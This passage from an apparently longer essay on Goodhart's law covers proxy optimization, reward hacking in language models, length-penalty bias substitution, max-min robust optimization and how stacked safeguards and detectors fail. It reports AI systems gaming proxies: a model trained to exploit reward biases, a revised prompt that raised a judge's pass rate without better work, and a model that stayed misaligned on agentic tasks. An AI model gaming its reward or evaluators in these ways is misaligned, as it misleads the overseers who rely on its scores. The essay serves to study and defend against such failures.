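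A rule against all ultra-processed food would burden people much more. Hall and colleagues estimated that, at 2,000 kcal a day, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals cost $106, compared with $151 for unprocessed ones. In the trial by Dicken and colleagues, ten of the 55 people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet, even though the food was free and delivered, and none dropped out while on the ultra-processed diet. A rule that lowered the energy density of dense foods, or made soft foods slower to eat, might achieve much of the benefit without changing what people buy.

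The argument about adult preferences is also weak when applied to children. The people who gained most from sugar rationing in Gracner's study were unborn or infants, and they had no say in what their parents ate. But rationing protected them by limiting every adult in the country, including those with no children. Keeping advertisements for sweets off daytime television would place almost no limit on those adults, though it would probably help children less than rationing did.

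## Diagnosing the failure, and what happens when the safeguard does not fit

A government choosing between a stake cap, a warning label and an advertising ban for gambling needs to know what is going wrong, because each solves a different problem. AI developers also need to find the cause when a system's scores rise but its work gets worse, and the decline looks much the same whatever the cause.

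### Three tests

One way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time. The three tests described here are an illustration, not an established procedure.

An evaluator can test for distribution shift by running the system in its old and new surroundings at the same optimization pressure. To test for extreme-value failure, the evaluator can keep the surroundings fixed and raise the pressure, for example by choosing the best of more candidates. To test for exploitation, the evaluator can replace the measure with one that is about as accurate but that nobody has had a chance to game, and see whether performance recovers.

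Suppose a travel website answers readers' questions with articles by freelance writers. For each question, the site draws some relevant articles at random, and a scoring model picks the one it rates most useful. Editors grade a sample of the chosen articles by hand. Over a year, the share they find useful falls from 80% to 54%.

During that year, the site began serving business travellers as well as holidaymakers, raised the number of candidates from 5 to 50, and started paying writers each time it showed their work. Some writers have since worked out which writing the scoring model rates highly. The site still has the articles from before the payments began, so the editors can test the changes separately.

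| Readers | Articles | Candidates | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidaymakers | Old | 5 | 80% |
| Business travellers | Old | 5 | 79% |
| Holidaymakers | Old | 50 | 76% |
| Holidaymakers | Current | 5 | 77% |
| Holidaymakers | Current | 50 | 54% |

Separately, the new readers cause a drop of 1 point, the extra candidates 4 and the gaming 3. Together they cause a drop of 26 points, rather than 8, because the extra candidates make the gaming far more damaging. In this example, 1% of current articles are gamed. These articles outscore all the others, but only 20% of them are useful. The chance of finding at least one gamed article is 4.9% among 5 candidates and 39.5% among 50.

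The editors can now change the measure by training a second scoring model on fresh ratings and keeping it secret from the writers. With 50 current candidates, the useful share rises from 54% to 76%, the same as for the old articles, so gaming accounts for 22 points of the loss. With 5 candidates, the same change gains only 3 points. Reliably detecting a 22-point difference takes about 70 graded articles in each setting, while a 3-point difference takes about 2,900. Testing for gaming at the pressure the site actually uses therefore needs fewer graded articles and is more realistic.

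This test can mislead. A second model makes different mistakes, so it may also stop overrating articles that nobody gamed. The editors can check for this by trying the swap on the old articles, where it should make little difference. If both models share a weakness, such as overrating long introductions, the swap won't reveal writers who exploit it.

The diagnosis also leaves open which safeguard to use, because two remedies that target different failures would each undo most of the damage. Going back to 5 candidates would raise the useful share to 77%, and keeping 50 candidates but using a scoring model that resists the gaming would raise it to 76%.

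All three tests assume that the editors can recognise a useful article. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that people use proxies because the true goal is hard to measure, so they may not know whether they are getting closer to it, and the effects may be delayed. Even if things are obviously getting worse, the cause might be adversaries or an unrelated event, such as a natural disaster, while the optimization is helping. A government can't check this by rerunning a year with a different target, the way a website can answer the same question again under different settings.

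### Failures that appear late

Garrabrant and the researcher Abram Demski later argued that the four types of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. Noise comes first, then mistaken causation, then extreme values and finally adversaries. Adversaries come last partly because they have a reason to wait until testing is over, and partly because a system's own search can produce them only once it is powerful enough.

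If so, a proxy that passes its tests at low pressure may still fail badly as the pressure rises, and solving the early problems is little evidence that the later ones are solved. The travel site's gaming problem looked smaller than its extreme-value problem with 5 candidates, but it was more than five times as large with 50.

The order is only a tendency. Distribution shift doesn't fit into it, because new surroundings can mislead a system without any extra optimization, as they do turtle hatchlings. A proxy can also fail when the model has barely moved from its starting point, as an example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows. A model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. If training raises that output's probability from 33% to 40%, the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats and the average proxy score is 0.4.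 If training instead raises one of the other outputs to 70%, the divergence is 0.28 nats, over twenty times as large, but the average score falls to 0.15. The result depends on whether the model moves towards the proxy's mistakes, which KL divergence alone doesn't measure.

### Safeguards in the wrong place

A novelty detector works better against accidental failures than against people trying to get past it. If the travel site's detector catches 90% of gamed articles, a writer who submits 20 different drafts still has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the drafts' chances are independent. The writer also learns which kinds of draft get through. Making the detector stricter then mostly hurts honest writers with an unusual style, because the gamed articles by that point look the most ordinary.

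Quantilization fails differently, because its guarantee can remain true but become useless. Take a 0.1-quantilizer that plans delivery trips and uses human drivers' plans as its base distribution. If those plans cause an accident once in 10,000 trips on dry roads, the quantilizer's plans cause at most one in 1,000. On icy roads, the drivers' plans might cause an accident once in 200 trips, which raises the limit to one in 20. The quantilizer will reach that limit if the fastest plans are the ones that lead to skids. Even with no optimization, when the system just imitates the drivers, there is still one accident in 200 trips. The company needs plans from people who know how to drive on ice, or a detector that hands over to a person when the roads are icy.

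Adversarial training can miss failures on new kinds of prompts because it searches for bad answers only to prompts the developer already has. A reward model that has learned to reject gibberish answers to English cookery questions may be no better at judging Polish legal advice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a related 2025 result by MacDiarmid and others, in which safety training worked on prompts like those used in training but the model stayed misaligned on agentic tasks. That result concerns safety training in general, but adversarial training on familiar prompts would leave the same gap.

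Mild optimization is wasteful when the only problem is noise. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus noise, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the top scorer out of 1,000 options gives an expected true value of 2.29, compared with 1.24 for a 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer therefore gives up almost half the available benefit and prevents no harm.

Unnecessary restraint is a less serious mistake than relying on a detector that an exploiter can fool. The restraint reduces performance somewhat, while the detector leaves the damage in place and may leave everyone believing that the problem is solved. This is a reason to use some restraint when the diagnosis is uncertain and the possible harm is large, though restraint wouldn't have made the icy roads safe.

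### When one fix creates another problem

A remedy can also fail when it targets exactly the right fault. Reward models tend to overrate long answers, so developers often subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on

reward = score − *λ* × (length / 100)

with length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They did four training runs at each of three values of *λ*, namely 0, 4 and 8.

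As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the team detected no change in sycophancy. When *λ* was 0, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been, so the length penalty caused both changes.

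Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that removing one bias from a reward doesn't remove the pressure to score well, so training exploits another bias that tends to occur with it. For example, caveats take up space, so a length penalty discourages them and makes answers sound surer. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, so shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy in other ways, perhaps by leaving less room for reasoning. Training also included a KL penalty, which didn't prevent the problem at the strength the team used.

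A standard benchmark would probably have missed this problem. Benchmarks for reward models usually score a fixed set of answers, but the problem appears in the answers a language model writes after training on the corrected reward. For example, two language models might both write long answers, one because it adds useful caveats and the other because it pads. The same length penalty could harm the first and improve the second, yet a benchmark built from other models' answers would give the corrected reward model the same score in both cases.

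Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same benchmark data, but different starting models. In one, the correction succeeds. In another, true quality improves but a second bias also shifts. Quality doesn't improve in the remaining two, because another bias takes over in one and the correction goes too far in the other. Any score calculated from the benchmark data is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of every benchmark answer.

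They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the team's own retest. Another twelve reported an improvement in the trained model's answers but didn't check whether other biases had changed.

One of the retests shows that a summary figure can hide length bias. A published correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now penalized length on one set of prompts, and all five favoured it on a set of maths problems. With one reward model, best-of-*N* accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

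The team recommends optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then checking their answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These checks can rule out a shift to any of the biases they measure, but not to one that nobody thought to measure.

### Are the failures really separate?

Length penalties show that developers can't always treat a proxy's faults one at a time. Critics of the matching idea can go further and argue that the failures themselves aren't separate.

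Optimization often causes the distribution shift, as when a language model trains against a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* names this shift as a key trigger of reward hacking. Exploiters also often succeed by pushing a proxy to extreme values, as the cuckoo chick does with its rapid calls. The travel site's writers would have gained much less from gaming if the site had searched fewer candidates for the highest score.

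The category of adversarial failure has also drawn criticism. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online essay, finds it extremely broad compared with the others and notes that Garrabrant defines it by the agents involved, while the other types are mostly statistical. The essay suggests splitting it into narrower types. In one, the incentive has the wrong peak, so the behaviour that scores best is harmful. In another, the peak is right but the slope nearby is bad. For example, if a government takes 10% of the income of people who earn up to £50,000 and 15% of the whole income of anyone who earns more, someone who earns £50,001 keeps about £2,500 less than someone who earns £50,000. Another possible type is corrupted information, as when executives with bonuses for high earnings inflate the figures.

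The same essay argues that regressional failure, the kind that comes from noise, isn't Goodhart's law. In Garrabrant's basketball example, if taller players are still better on average, height is as good a measure at the top of the range as in the middle. That supports leaving noise out of the threefold scheme.

In a comment on the essay, Manheim wrote that adversarial failure was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure with a different cause, such as conflicting goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "extreme value" describes how the proxy diverges from the goal, while "exploiter" describes who is causing the divergence. A single case can then be both, and a developer needs to know both, because a limit on extreme values may stop the current exploit while the person behind it looks for another.

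Some failures fit none of the three categories well. Neth discusses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several good things compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them. In one of Neth's examples, happiness *x* and beauty *y* are equally valuable, and a society can afford any combination with

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The process starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6, but measures only happiness. At first it can raise happiness to about 3.6 without giving up any beauty, which brings the total to 6.6. After that, more happiness costs beauty. The process ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a lower total than it started with.

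The measure of happiness is perfectly accurate throughout, the surroundings stay the same and nobody cheats. This is closest to extreme-value failure because optimizing less would help, but requiring a minimum level of beauty would work just as well. Setting that minimum requires at least a rough way to measure beauty. Neth raises the same difficulty about replacing the proxy over time or using several at once, so none of these methods protects something that nobody can measure.

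### Planning for the worst proxy

The strongest evidence that the safeguards overlap is mathematical. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a correlated proxy. They ask how an agent should act if the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy under the trusted policy. They treat this as a max-min problem, in which the agent maximizes its reward while an imaginary adversary chooses, from these functions, the one that makes that reward lowest.

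The answer turns out to be a form of mild optimization. To see why, scale both rewards so that under the trusted policy they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true reward *R* has a correlation of *r* with the proxy *P*, we can write it as

*R* = *r* *P* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

Here *Z* is everything the proxy leaves out. It also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it doesn't correlate with *P*. Nothing else about it is known.

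If a new policy takes each action in each situation *L* times as often as the trusted policy does, its average true reward equals the trusted policy's average of *L* × *R*. If the new policy's average proxy reward is *G*, the proxy part contributes *rG*. The adversary controls only *Z*, and does the most damage by making *Z* low for the actions the new policy takes more often than the trusted policy does.

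How much damage that does depends on how unevenly *L* varies. Its average under the trusted policy is 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence *χ*². The proxy accounts for *G*² of that variance, because the new policy visits high-scoring situations more often. The remaining *χ*² − *G*² is what the adversary can use, so

worst true reward = *r* *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *G*²)

Liu and colleagues derive the same expression with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimizing under constraints. An agent that maximizes this expression tries to raise its proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from the trusted policy. The penalty is very close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, so planning against an adversary and holding back from extremes are the same thing here. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier proofs of this kind, including one from 2021 by Derman and others,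 for cases where the uncertainty about each situation is separate.

The formula also discourages novelty. If the trusted policy never visits some situation, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low. The program estimates *L* with the same kind of network that Laidlaw and colleagues used, which also detects novelty.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw's in the same five environments, with five training runs per policy. In the table, the trusted policy scores 0 and higher is better. The worst case is the lowest reward consistent with the assumed correlation, excluding situations the trusted policy never visited.

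| Environment | True reward, Laidlaw's penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw's penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato gridworld | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min method had a better worst case in all five environments, as expected, since it optimizes for that. Its true reward was lower than that of Laidlaw's method in three of the five. This comparison favours Laidlaw's method, because its setting was again chosen for the best true reward, while the max-min setting was chosen for the best worst case.

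Every worst case in the table is below 0, so neither method guarantees an improvement on the trusted policy. Part of the difference between the methods comes from how well they estimate *L*. When Liu and colleagues trained the estimating network for longer, the worst case under Laidlaw's penalty improved in all four environments where they tried it. In the tomato gridworld, the worst case reached −1.09, better than the max-min result, though that policy entered unfamiliar situations about three times as often.

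They also tested the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly chosen reward functions at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had a higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which supports using it when the true reward is very uncertain. A developer who has good reason to trust a particular proxy may prefer the milder method for its higher reward.

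### Why the difference still matters

A defender of matching can accept this mathematics, because the formula's inputs have to come from elsewhere. For example, if a policy has a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a correlation of 0.9 means its true reward is at least 0.15 standard deviations above the trusted policy's. With a correlation of 0.5, its true reward could be as much as 1 standard deviation below.

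The correlation can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without any change in the policy, either because the surroundings change or because someone learns what the proxy rewards and exploits it. The developer would keep using 0.9 in the formula and trust a guarantee that no longer applies.

Finding the new correlation takes different evidence in each case. After a change of surroundings, the developer needs examples from the new conditions, with some measure of their true reward. Ordinary examples are little help against an exploiter, because they don't show how the proxy scores the inputs the exploiter will choose. Someone has to search for attacks instead. If the only concern is the agent's own optimization, data from the trusted policy may be enough.

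The methods also assume different worst cases. Liu and colleagues' adversary can choose any reward with the right correlation, but it can't change the environment or tamper with the proxy. In minimax-regret training, the adversary chooses the training levels, and the method assumes the reward is correct. An agent that is robust to one kind of adversary may have no protection against the other.

One penalty can cover several failures, so the overlap weakens the claim that each failure needs its own mechanism, but not the claim that each needs its own evidence.

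### Sorting remedies by where they act

Two reviews from 2026 organize the remedies without relying on the three failures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts them by where developers intervene. Developers can make the reward richer, for example by scoring accuracy and tone separately or checking each step of an argument. They can control the optimization with drift penalties, limits on reward size and early stopping. They can also keep updating the reward model as the language model changes.

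The survey's grouping does not follow the threefold scheme. It puts importance weighting, which corrects for distribution shift, with the limits on optimization. It also groups retraining the evaluator on a language model's latest answers with adversarial training, because both keep the evaluator up to date as the model changes.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* starts from what the optimizer changes, which can be a model's weights, the choice among its answers or its written instructions, and considers which defences carry over from one to another. A protected test set is useful for all three. A KL penalty has no exact equivalent for instructions, because a single added line can completely change a model's behaviour. Developers might limit the number of edits instead. In one case the paper describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting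 vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

Sorting by intervention shows developers which safeguards they can use. A company that rents a language model over the internet usually can't add a KL penalty to the model's training, but it can choose from fewer answers, edit the instructions and check the results. Sorting by failure helps the company decide which of these is likely to work. For example, if its customers start asking about a new product, choosing from fewer answers won't give the model any information about it.

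### Using several safeguards together

If a diagnosis can be wrong and failures can combine, the obvious response is to use several safeguards at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends both limiting drift and repairing the reward, because weaker optimization doesn't correct a bad reward, and a repaired reward may still fail under strong enough optimization.

How much protection this adds depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of bad answers would together miss only 0.1%. But if half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% of bad answers get past all three, and an exploiter will look for that blind spot. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that a panel of AI judges can share a preference for long answers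 or familiar phrases, so their agreement proves little.

Updating the reward model and the language model together can also give them shared blind spots, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends adding outside evidence, such as fresh human judgments.

Extra checks also reject more good work. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, together they reject about 14%.

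Safeguards can also interfere with each other's guarantees. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of a model's answers and always gets the top score. Best-of-50 selection picks it 4.9% of the time, which the developer might accept. If a new prompt makes the exploit ten times as common, the same selection picks it 39.5% of the time. The cap of 50 still works as designed, but it only limits how much selection increases the exploit's frequency relative to the prompted model, which nobody had checked. If the developer later trains a new model on the selected answers, the exploit becomes part of the new model's normal behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* therefore recommends testing the whole combination, even when each part has passed its own tests.

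Even so, a second safeguard can be worth having when it seems to add little. The travel site could retrain its scoring model to resist gaming and also go back to 5 candidates. While the retraining works, using fewer candidates raises the useful share only from 76% to 80%. If the writers find a new trick that works as well as the old one, using fewer candidates keeps the share at 77% instead of 54%.
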